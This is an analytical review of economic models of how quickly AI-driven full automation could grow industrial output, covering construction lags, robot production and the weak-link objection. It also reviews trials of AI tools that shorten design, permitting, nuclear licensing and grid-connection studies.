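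| Construction lag | One kind of capital, a = 0.8 | One kind of capital, a = 1.6 | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 3 months | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 1.17 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| 2 years | 1.84 | 1.28 | 1.41 |

With a = 0.8, cutting the lag from two years to three months reduces the doubling time from about 1.8 years to 1.0. The lag is eight times shorter, but the doubling time falls by less than half because a finished factory still needs 15 months (1/0.8 years) to produce its own value. The effect is weaker in the full model, where the lag applies only to structures, which make up about half of the capital. There, the same cut raises the growth rate from 0.49 to 0.73 a year.

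The lag in these models is also shorter than the construction time. Builders use their materials gradually, so in a one-year project the average beam or pipe sits idle for about six months before the project is finished. Binder therefore sets the lag at about half the construction time, so a two-year lag represents a four-year project. That rule doesn't work after construction. Nearly all of a fab's capital is already in place during its yield ramp, so each month of low output adds almost a full month to the lag.

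Most factories take one to two years to build, and Binder thinks that robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. He gives about six months as current best practice and cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, but that took nearly eight months. Even if robots cut a two-year build to six months, the economy's doubling time would only fall from about 14 months to 12, assuming equipment takes about five weeks to arrive. Each factory would open a year and a half sooner, so faster construction would bring forward the first automated factories much more than it would speed up growth after that.

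Lags matter more when capital is more productive. Steel that spends two years in an unfinished building misses one doubling if the economy doubles every two years, but six if it doubles every four months. In the column for a = 1.6, cutting the lag from two years to three months reduces the doubling time by more than half.

For the same reason, better technology raises growth less if lags stay long. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double if robots become twice as easy to make. In the one-capital model, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 doubles the growth rate when there is no lag, but raises it by only about 44 percent when there is a two-year lag.

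For his headline result, Binder uses average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. With the other costs included, they bring the growth rate to 0.59 and the doubling time to 1.2 years:

| Added at each step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, no lags | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and drilling | 0.70 | 1.0 |
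| Construction and equipment lags | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from a standard economic model of how much people save when saving pays well. Letting people consume part of the output slows growth more than any other step in the table. Binder thinks competition would keep consumption down. If two countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested all its output and the other only half, the first would have about twice the second's production after two years.

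### Better production methods

American companies chose their 2017 production methods when labor was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of the series, Binder works out how much faster the economy could grow with methods that suit cheap robot labor and use only technology that exists or once existed.

Because growth is faster in this version, he models lags in more detail, with a separate lag for each industry. For an economy with AGI, he removes all time spent on regulation and administration. He assumes physical work matches the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated, with robot crews working nonstop and heavy use of prefabricated parts. Some steps still have a physical minimum time, such as hardening concrete, curing furnace linings and ramping up a new fab's yield. He leaves out suppliers' backlogs because they reflect queues rather than production time.

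These assumptions are favorable. Robots can't remove permit requirements, so eliminating regulatory time requires governments to cooperate. The fastest builds on record also had advantages that most projects lack.

Binder then looks for savings in how industries produce. He has the most trust in the saving from dropping everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and truck cabs. With the shortened lags, this saving alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

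Another saving comes from using older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery for each ton of steel. The older mill is preferable when labor is nearly free and machinery is scarce. Binder finds that the Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies kept replacing workers with machines. He therefore lets the model use production methods from any of five years for 97 industries whose products have stayed similar enough to compare. If the model has this option only for the goods he can compare most reliably, such as those measured by weight or energy content, and also leaves out the offices, growth reaches 1.12 a year.

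Binder also allows for better management. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He assumes AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, since the rest reflects things like location, pricing and data errors. The threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run companies looks high by comparison, though the measures aren't identical.

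Finally, designers could make equipment that is cheaper and wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, it makes little sense to build a machine to last 30 years, since for most of that time it would be a tiny part of the economy. It is uncertain how far designers could take this. For his most optimistic case, Binder uses limits that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated for each type of equipment, and he acknowledges that no measurements support them. But his wider conclusions don't depend on them. In one combination of all the savings, using Claude's limits raises growth from 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

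Binder's central estimate is that automated industry would double every four to eight months, a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year. Only the slow end is based on his better-supported savings. He also hasn't recalculated how quickly the new methods would use up raw materials.

### Objections and replies

Full automation is the assumption in these models that economists are most likely to reject. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links would slow a growth explosion. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the gain from improving all the others.

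Binder replies that a few such tasks would matter less than they seem to, because people whom robots replaced elsewhere could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that would take about five years, during which AI might learn the remaining tasks. The argument works well for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well for tasks such as adjusting the optics of a lithography machine, which a former office worker might need years to learn.

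Even a model with 398 industries is coarse. The capital data cover only about 70 groups, so a chip fab is assigned the average capital needs of all electronics manufacturing. Using fewer industries seems, if anything, to lower the growth rate, which for the US is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. But averages can also hide a single product that is hard to expand. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested advanced chips as an example. djbinder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck.

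Another reader asked who would buy all this output. The economy will keep building factories only if someone wants them, and most people can use only so many cars. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only three or four doublings, and he expects competition between companies and between countries to motivate growth beyond that.

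Governments might also refuse to allow such growth. Binder agrees that regulation would slow it but doubts that regulation could stop it everywhere, since a country that permitted the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbors. The input-output tables provide no evidence for or against this political prediction.

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A user who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder's claim is conditional on full automation. He writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

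Binder is less concerned about slow adoption. He argues that it would delay the explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years is a long time if the question is how soon AI would be widely used once it is capable enough.

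## Models of the transition from today's economy

Even if a fully automated economy would grow quickly, the transition to it could start slowly. Machinery makes up about 17 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, but about 1 percent in the United States today. Factories would first have to make the machine tools that make more machine tools, and almost no general-purpose robots exist to run them. How long this early buildup takes largely determines how soon automated industry could help build fabs, power plants and data centers.

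### How long the first doubling takes

In the second part of his series, Binder starts with a simple case. Investors put a fixed share of today's output into a new automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. The sector becomes as large as today's whole economy after t years:

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gk/s)

In this formula, g is the sector's growth rate, s is the share of GDP that investors put into it each year, and k is the value of the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Because s is inside the logarithm, the size of the investment matters much less than the growth rate. The United States now spends about 13 percent of GDP on structures, equipment and housing. Binder calculates that total output would double in about five years if all of that went into the automated sector, and in about twelve years if only 0.1 percent of GDP did.

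For a more realistic estimate, Binder models the transition across 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much capacity to add. No industry can produce more than its existing buildings and machines allow. New capital must come from the output left after industries have used their materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. The planner keeps consumption at today's level so that living standards don't fall.

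The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 15 years would still spend most of that time building up heavy industry and switch to shoe factories only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip also does best to head for the fast road first.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them that redirecting other production increases their output substantially. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital per dollar of output. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years after full automation utility output would reach two, four and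 eight times today's level if new capital started working immediately.

| Assumptions | Two times | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, factories run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost, factories run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same costs, factories run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With factories running around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached the mix at which it grows fastest.

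Binder finds that scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines would bring the first doubling forward by a few months at most. The US economy has about $50 trillion worth of them, but most are in use for things people need, and houses would not work well as factories.

### Construction lags and saving

Adding construction lags slows the transition considerably. The next table shows how many years utilities take to double and, in parentheses, to quadruple, if factories run around the clock and the same lag applies to all new capital.

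| Largest share of output that people save | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50 percent | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30 percent | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

With no limit on saving, a one-year construction lag delays the first doubling by more than three years. Once the economy is growing steadily, a similar lag on structures adds only about three months to each doubling. The early delay is longer partly because the model starts with no projects under way, so nothing new opens until the first lag has passed. The transition also involves several rounds of building. Machine-tool plants have to open before they can equip turbine factories, which have to open before they can supply power plants. Faster construction therefore helps most at the start, when cutting the lag from a year to six months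 brings the first doubling forward by about a year and a half.

Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, based on half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment. He uses this lag to reach his published estimate that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

The half-year lag may be too short for power plants. By Binder's rule that the lag is about half the construction time, it represents a one-year project, but large US power plants have historically taken two to six years. Crews can finish a large solar farm in one to two years, so the four-year estimate requires either that power companies build mostly solar farms and similarly quick projects, or that robots make the other projects much faster to build.

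The estimate also requires people to save far more than they do now. With no limit on saving, the planner reinvests over 60 percent of output by the second year and nearly 90 percent by the fourth, and Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long. A limit of 50 percent adds little time, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand much faster anyway. But US private investment is now only about 18 percent of GDP. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the first doubling takes almost six years even without a lag.

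Binder expects AGI to set off an investment boom because automated factories would be very profitable. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. A developer who couldn't match those bids might find it harder to build a power plant in the first years after AGI than before it.

The model also assumes that investors act at once and that builders already know how to use robots, which makes the transition too fast. But it starts from today's economy, and industry will probably be somewhat more automated by the time AGI arrives, which makes the modeled transition too slow. Binder doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

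### How fast factories could make robots

With factories running around the clock, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. He compares this with an estimate by Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Demand for robots would be almost unlimited, but people would still run the factories.

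They first looked at how quickly manufacturers had responded to sudden demand in the past. During the Second World War, for example, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. A similar acceleration would let manufacturers of robotic arms, drones and other mature products double their output every 10 to 16 months. That range doesn't apply to humanoid robots, whose output was already doubling every six months, though manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025.

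The scarcest parts for humanoids are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Reducer makers now produce enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if every reducer went to humanoids. Their current expansion plans would support 1.5 to 3 million a year by 2030. If demand surged, they might increase production 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

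Manufacturers would also need new factories. The fastest builds in China take six to nine months, while those in the West usually take two years or more. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, three years after the surge begins. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well.

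Binder calls the two projections broadly comparable, but his model depends on the more optimistic part of Denain and Rivière's range. If output doubles every year, the total number of robots is about 1.4 times the current yearly output. Reaching 20 million robots after four years would therefore require factories to be making about 14 million a year at that point, and 7 million a year after three years. That is more than twice what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. However, they leave out robots that help build robots, which could speed up production after the first few years.

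According to Koetsier's *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months*, the Shanghai company AgiBot shipped 5,000 humanoids in one quarter, as many as in its previous three years. At that pace, AgiBot would ship 20,000 a year, more than the whole world made in 2025. World output would have to double about every eight months from its 2025 level to reach 5 million a year by the end of 2030, and AgiBot is growing faster than that.

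These sales are weak evidence of demand for robot labor, though. Denain and Rivière say most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Cost is another obstacle. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, while Binder assumes $30,000 for a finished robot. Suppliers won't invest in large production lines until demand grows, and buyers are waiting for prices to fall. Robots that could replace workers would probably break this deadlock, because many customers would buy them even at today's prices.

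### Human workers directed by AI

While robots are scarce, AI could raise output by directing people. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them. The system could also redesign a factory's processes and coordinate many crews at once. In their Forethought note, they get the tenfold gain by multiplying factors of two for better workers, three for better-run companies and two for more manual workers, then rounding down from twelve.

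The factor for better workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produced about 20 percent more than average. If output is normally distributed, roughly the best worker in a thousand would be three standard deviations above average and produce 60 percent more. A second study implies 90 percent. Davidson and Hadshar round this up to a factor of two because AI might help people outperform today's best workers. But the best workers may owe part of their advantage to strength, dexterity or long practice, which advice can't provide.

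Trials of AI assistants in office work also suggest that the gains depend on who uses them. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* points out that novice customer support agents gained a lot and experts gained nothing, while experienced programmers became slower on software they had built themselves. It argues that AI mostly brings weaker workers closer to the best ones, which can happen only once. Davidson and Hadshar likewise treat their tenfold increase as a one-time gain.

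The threefold gain from better-run companies assumes that AI could raise an average company's productivity by two standard deviations. As the previous section noted, Binder expects AI to close only about a third of the spread between plants. Multiplying this gain by the first gain also counts some improvement twice, because some companies are more productive partly because they have better workers.

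Davidson and Hadshar cite no study for the last factor, a doubling from office workers moving to manual jobs. Twice as many workers would need twice as many tools or extra shifts on the same ones. Steel mills and chemical plants, on which the transition would depend heavily, mostly run around the clock already, so more workers would add little there.

The estimate multiplies three uncertain numbers, so it is very sensitive to them. If each gain were half as large, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise 4.5-fold instead of twelvefold. The gains could also be larger in poorer countries, where workers and companies have further to catch up. Construction may have more room to improve than steelmaking, because many building sites are idle at night and some, like TSMC's in Arizona, have lacked experienced workers.

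### The weak-link objection

All these estimates assume that AI can eventually take over nearly every task in production. Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks it can't yet do will hold back the gains from the rest. In their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of every task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ were zero, an economy would need its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. As long as σ is below one, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if machines do all the others in unlimited amounts. Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3.

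Suppose that AI could suddenly do an unlimited amount of some tasks, which now account for a share x of costs, and nothing else changed. Output would then rise by a factor of

(1/(1−x))^(σ/(1−σ))

If those tasks were a third of the economy, roughly the share Jones and Tonetti assume for cognitive work, output would rise by less than 20 percent. If they were 95 percent, output would rise only about 3.6-fold.

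Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread over time, including in research. If machines keep improving as they have across US business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In both cases, growth speeds up most when the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

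The historical evidence behind these simulations is shaky. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each was automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". By their central estimate, machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

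The past may also be a poor guide if AI learns many tasks at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because the author expects automation much earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

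Jones and Tonetti's results conflict with Binder's partly because they forecast GDP, which includes services such as childcare and legal advice, while Binder forecasts physical output. If AI never learned to look after children, GDP would grow more slowly, but factories could still multiply. Only weak links in mining, manufacturing and construction would hold factories back.

### When freed workers can fill the gaps

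Binder's reply to the weak-link objection, that output could grow twentyfold even if people still had to do one task in 20, depends on freed workers moving to the tasks that remain. The mathematics behind this appears in Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. If a fraction f of tasks can't be automated, machines do unlimited amounts of the others, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

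(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With f = 1/20 and σ = 0.3, output rises about 72-fold. Jones and Tonetti calculate a 3.6-fold gain for the same case, exactly one-twentieth as much, because they assume in that calculation that nobody changes jobs. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, output would still rise twentyfold, which is Binder's figure.

But Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their simulations, and growth still speeds up slowly. Their disagreement with Binder is therefore about how quickly machines will take over most tasks. Binder's reply explains why a few leftover tasks needn't stop growth, but it doesn't show that AI will soon do all the others.

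The reply also assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs. Suppose that 5 percent of workers do those jobs now and only one in ten of the others can learn them in time. The share of the workforce available for those jobs would rise from 5 to 14.5 percent, so output could grow almost threefold before labor became scarce. If half of the others could learn them, output could grow about tenfold.

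The number of machines also limits growth. Erdil and Besiroglu caution that if AI adds only nine times as much work as people do now, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could do the work of at most 100 million people. In the first years after AGI, a shortage of chips and robots would probably limit growth before a shortage of people did.

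Extra workers let industry build more projects at once, but they don't necessarily shorten each one. If a skilled team still takes three months to install a machine, twenty teams can install twenty machines at the same time, but each installation takes three months. Binder's reply is therefore a stronger argument about total output than about lead times.

Erdil and Besiroglu also weigh several other reasons why growth might not reach 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth:

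- **Regulation.** Governments could restrict AI, but they would have to do so almost everywhere and for decades, despite the wealth and military power they would be giving up.
- **Fixed resources.** Land and energy must eventually limit growth, but people have built on only about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land. Output could grow more than sixtyfold before land ran out, even with no gain in efficiency.
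- **Slow investment.** The world's stock of buildings and machines would have to grow by about 30 percent a year. China's economy has sustained growth of around 10 percent and reached about 15 percent in its best years.
- **Slow automation of physical work.** If robots took over manual tasks gradually over 80 years, growth might never become explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu find this one of the more convincing objections, but consider 30 to 40 years the slowest likely pace.

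They judge each of these unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and put the chance that AI will cause it by the end of the century at about even. But if the physical transition took 30 years, widespread use would still come long after the capability existed.

Human supervision could also become a weak link. If AI were still so unreliable that people had to do or check a quarter of all tasks, and σ were one third, output would rise only eightfold by their formula. Erdil and Besiroglu think that could be enough to prevent explosive growth.

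### Would AGI know which machines to build?

How much work would be left for people depends partly on whether anyone knows how to build the right robots. In the fifth part of his series, Binder assumes an AI system that can do essentially all remote work and argues that it could also learn to operate machines, as people do when they fly drones or perform surgery by remote control.

He then uses a US database of occupations to sort the work of a self-reproducing industrial economy by what it requires. More than half either becomes unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6 percent is operating vehicles and other machines, and 8 percent is inspecting and measuring. The remaining third needs movement and manual skill. About half of that manual work is in factories, a third is in construction and other outdoor jobs, and the rest is in maintenance, repair and installation.

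Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but engineers have to program their movements in advance. An AI system that could see a misplaced part and adjust would make the same arms useful for many more jobs. He also argues that robots don't need humanlike hands, pointing to amputees who farm and weld with two-fingered metal hooks that have no sense of touch. This suggests that intelligence can make up for crude hardware.

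The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more skeptical. He argues that human dexterity depends on about 17,000 touch sensors in each hand, which robot designers have barely tried to imitate. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar give two further reasons why AI may automate physical work later than cognitive work: physical tasks are more varied, and collecting data on them is expensive.

Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks would be beyond today's robot hardware, even if AGI controlled it. The hardest involve loose cables and work done by feel, such as plugging in a connector that the worker can't see. He expects engineers to solve most of these problems during the years it would take to manufacture enough robots anyway, so the problems would cause little extra delay. But he hasn't checked construction work task by task, and is optimistic about it because most of it is coarse and heavy.

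That description fits foundations and steel frames better than the inside of a fab, where crews may have to make 100,000 connections between tools and utilities. Even if robots could do 95 percent of the work across the economy, they might do a much smaller share of the work inside a fab. Binder suggests designing equipment with connectors that machines can easily reach and join. That would help most in newly designed plants, because a company that copied an existing fab to save time, as TSMC did in Arizona, would also copy a layout designed for human workers.

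## Trials of AI in design, scheduling and paperwork

Companies and public agencies have begun to try AI on work that needs no robots, such as drawings, schedules and documents. In several trials, a task that used to take weeks or months took days. But the trials covered only single tasks, and none compared the opening dates of similar projects with and without AI. Any effect on a whole project's lead time therefore has to be inferred from the time saved on one task.

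### Design and engineering

Design has the least evidence. *DrafterBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can revise civil-engineering drawings, for example by adding a label or changing an entry in a table. It has 1,920 tasks of 12 types, based on a study of real revision documents, with instructions that vary in quality as they would in an office. To edit the files, an agent must choose the right software tools from a set of 46.

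A benchmark like this can show which revisions an agent gets right, but not whether the agent would shorten a schedule, because the test isn't part of a real project. The developers describe the work as monotonous and low-tech. A design office could automate all of it and still have to wait for a soil survey or a decision from the client.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found about 20 percent less schedule delay on projects with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a facility that engineers update as the design changes. The 20 percent applies only to the delay, so a fab planned for 60 months that would have finished ten months late would save two months out of 70, or about 3 percent. Part of that gain may come from having one shared model, with or without AI.

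### Scheduling and progress tracking

Buildots, a Tel Aviv company, sells software that tracks progress on building sites. Contractors film the site, and the software turns the footage into a 3D model and combines it with the design and the schedule. A manager could then see that the cabling on one floor is behind before the next crew arrives to close the ceiling.

Contractors want the product. Thibault (2026), in *Buildots raises $130M as data center projects surge*, reported that the company's customers include several of the largest US builders and that they now routinely sign multiyear contracts worth more than a million dollars. The company's chief executive promised that "the AI era will be built on schedule," but the article gave no figure for how much earlier any building had opened. Customers may also be paying for other benefits, such as a record that settles disputes over which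 work a subcontractor has finished.

According to headlines in Construction Dive's *Construction Technology*, the contractor Suffolk plans to embed AI engineers in its projects, and the contractor McCarthy is partnering with the software company Palantir on AI. These are plans, so they provide no evidence about build times yet. To test the tools usefully, a contractor would need to choose at random which of its projects get them and then compare how late each project finishes.

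Progress tracking can help only with delays that someone on the site can fix. At Meta's Prometheus data center, finished tents had no power because the gas plants weren't ready, and tracking progress with cameras wouldn't have made the plants ready any sooner.

### Environmental reviews

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects that they fund or approve. The most thorough study, an environmental impact statement, usually takes two to four years, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024). This government laboratory develops AI tools for these reviews, called PermitAI.

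The laboratory and OpenAI tested how well AI agents can draft parts of such statements. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents 102 tasks drawn from published statements, in which they had to write a subsection using scientific and regulatory documents. The agents did better than simpler systems that retrieve and summarize relevant passages, but the researchers saw room for improvement. According to OpenAI (2026), 19 experts judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time.

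That is a modest saving, even though the agents worked under favorable conditions, with precise instructions and all the relevant sources. OpenAI cautions that the agents may not detect outdated or contradictory sources unless someone tells them to check.

The effect on the whole review would be smaller still. If a review takes three years and drafting takes up nine months of that, cutting drafting time by 15 percent would save about six weeks, or 4 percent of the total. OpenAI expects average approval times to fall from months to weeks eventually, but the benchmark didn't measure approval times, so it can't support that forecast.

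Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* reports larger savings on other tasks. Searching past reviews became about 50 percent more efficient, based on feedback from test users. In more than ten real cases, another tool cut the time needed to sort and summarize public comments by 94 percent on average, not counting the time the agency then spends replying to them. Both figures come from the laboratory, which developed the tools and is looking for commercial partners.

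### Nuclear licensing

Paperwork is more likely to be on the critical path for a nuclear reactor than for a fab, because a reactor developer needs a regulator's approval before it can build the plant. TSMC, by contrast, was still collecting permits three years into construction in Arizona.

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory had a Microsoft tool draft one chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter described an imaginary gas-cooled reactor inside a real test facility. Nuclear safety analysts read the draft and estimated that starting from it would take about 50 percent less time than writing the document by hand. Nobody timed either method, and no earlier document in the same format existed for comparison.

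The draft also had serious mistakes. It described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that the reactor didn't have. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, though the test facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. It included some of the AI agents' messages to one another. Sinha Roy and colleagues blame many of the problems on GPT-4o, an old model that was the only one they could use in the government's secure cloud.

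In a second trial, the Department of Energy (2026) reported that Gordian, an AI system from the company Everstar, had turned a safety analysis for a generic reactor into 208 pages of a license application in one day, which typically takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the result and judged it to be of high quality, but the one day doesn't include this check. The department helped run the trial and has an interest in its success. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the department also plans a separate tool to record and resolve discrepancies in such documents, which suggests that checking them still takes considerable work.

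Licensing NuScale's small reactor with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took seven years and cost $500 million, according to *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026). Even if the whole five-week saving is real, it is less than 2 percent of that time. But an application has many parts, and AI might save a few weeks on each.

To find the source of the delay, Dave, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, and his team analyzed more than 1,200 documents from the licensing of advanced reactors. They found that 95 percent of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants raised no issue that blocked approval. Many were routine requests for information. The team proposes that AI agents handle these exchanges for both sides, which would save the time each side spends waiting for the other.

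Dave puts the result at 15 months and $28 million. But the same presentation concludes that the method would shorten reviews by 65 percent, which would reduce NuScale's seven years to almost two and a half. Neither figure comes from a completed license. A presidential order also now requires the NRC to finish reviews in 18 months, so shorter reviews in the next few years won't by themselves show that AI sped them up.

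Trials on real applications have started. An NRC presentation lists pilot projects that include renewing the license of Idaho State University's small reactor.

### Grid-connection studies

Automation has gone furthest in grid-connection studies. In these studies, the grid operator simulates the grid with a proposed power plant added and looks for lines that would overload. It then works out which upgrades would prevent the overloads and who should pay for them. Operators usually study many proposed plants together, because each plant changes the power flows caused by the others.

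PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses an AI tool called HyperQ to check applications for errors and missing information before these studies begin. Google's sister company Tapestry developed the tool. According to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, HyperQ analyzes applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, while such checks normally take weeks.

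Nobody has yet shown that the tool makes PJM's process as a whole faster. In late April 2026, PJM (2026) announced that more than 800 projects had applied. In early August, it announced that it had accepted more than 700 of them (PJM, *Over 700 new generation projects accepted into first cycle*, 2026). The review therefore took about three months, even though software could read each file in minutes. PJM says it will evaluate the tool's effect during this first round of studies.

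The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has automated the studies themselves with SUGAR, software from Pearl Street Technologies. SUGAR adds the proposed plants to a model of the grid, finds the lines that would overload, selects upgrades, divides the cost and reruns the simulation to confirm that the upgrades work. It chooses upgrades by rules that engineers wrote, so the results show what automation can do without the kind of AI that drafts documents.

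MISO tested SUGAR by repeating a study that its engineers had already finished. David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), wrote in *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation* that software took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years by hand, with largely similar results. He cited a MISO presentation on SUGAR. Webinar answers published by ESIG (2025), an association of grid specialists, put the match with the earlier analysis at 99.2 percent.

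This is the best before-and-after comparison among these trials, because the software did the same work as the engineers and anyone could compare the answers. It probably still overstates the time saved, because a repeat study can start from data engineers have already corrected, and the two years may include time spent waiting for something else. Westphal (2025), a MISO manager, describes the change more cautiously, as one from months to days, in the presentation *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*.

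### From a faster study to a working power plant

MISO's schedule shows how much sooner a power plant could open if MISO's studies were faster. After reviewing applications, MISO studies the projects in three phases and then negotiates an agreement with each developer. The table uses the durations Westphal gives and assumes that an automated study takes ten days.

| Step (days) | MISO's schedule | First study automated | All three studies automated |
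|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 study | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Phase 2 study | 105 | 105 | 10 |
| Phase 3 study | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Connection agreement | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| Total | 373 | 283 | 138 |

Automating the first study saves 90 days, or about a quarter of the process. If a developer starts building a solar farm as soon as it has an agreement and needs 18 months, the farm would open after about 27 months instead of 30. Running the study ten times as fast would cut the total time by about 10 percent.

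In practice, MISO's process takes three to four years. Many developers drop out, sometimes late, and historically only about 20 percent of projects have reached an agreement. When a project leaves, the power flows change and the remaining projects may need different upgrades, so MISO must repeat studies. In October 2025, Westphal reported that late departures from the 2019 to 2021 rounds were still delaying later rounds. A project delayed this way does not benefit from having its own first study finished early.

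The same problem means that automation could eventually save much more than 90 days. Rosner wrote that software developers report cutting repeat studies from weeks or months to days or less. If MISO could repeat every study that quickly, departures would cause much less delay. MISO aims to cut the whole process to one year by its 2028 round, according to S&P Global. That would let some plants open two or three years sooner. But MISO is also limiting how many projects can apply each year, so software would account for only part of the time saved.

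So far, switching to the new software has taken time. MISO delayed its 2023 round, which had 123 gigawatts of proposed plants, while it found out whether the software could help, according to RTO Insider's *2023 Queue Cycle Delayed into 2025 as MISO Seeks Software Help*. RTO Insider's *MISO to Skip 2024 Queue Cycle While it Automates Study Process* reported that MISO then accepted no new projects for 2024. MISO finished the first study for its 2022 round in July 2025 and said SUGAR made that date possible.

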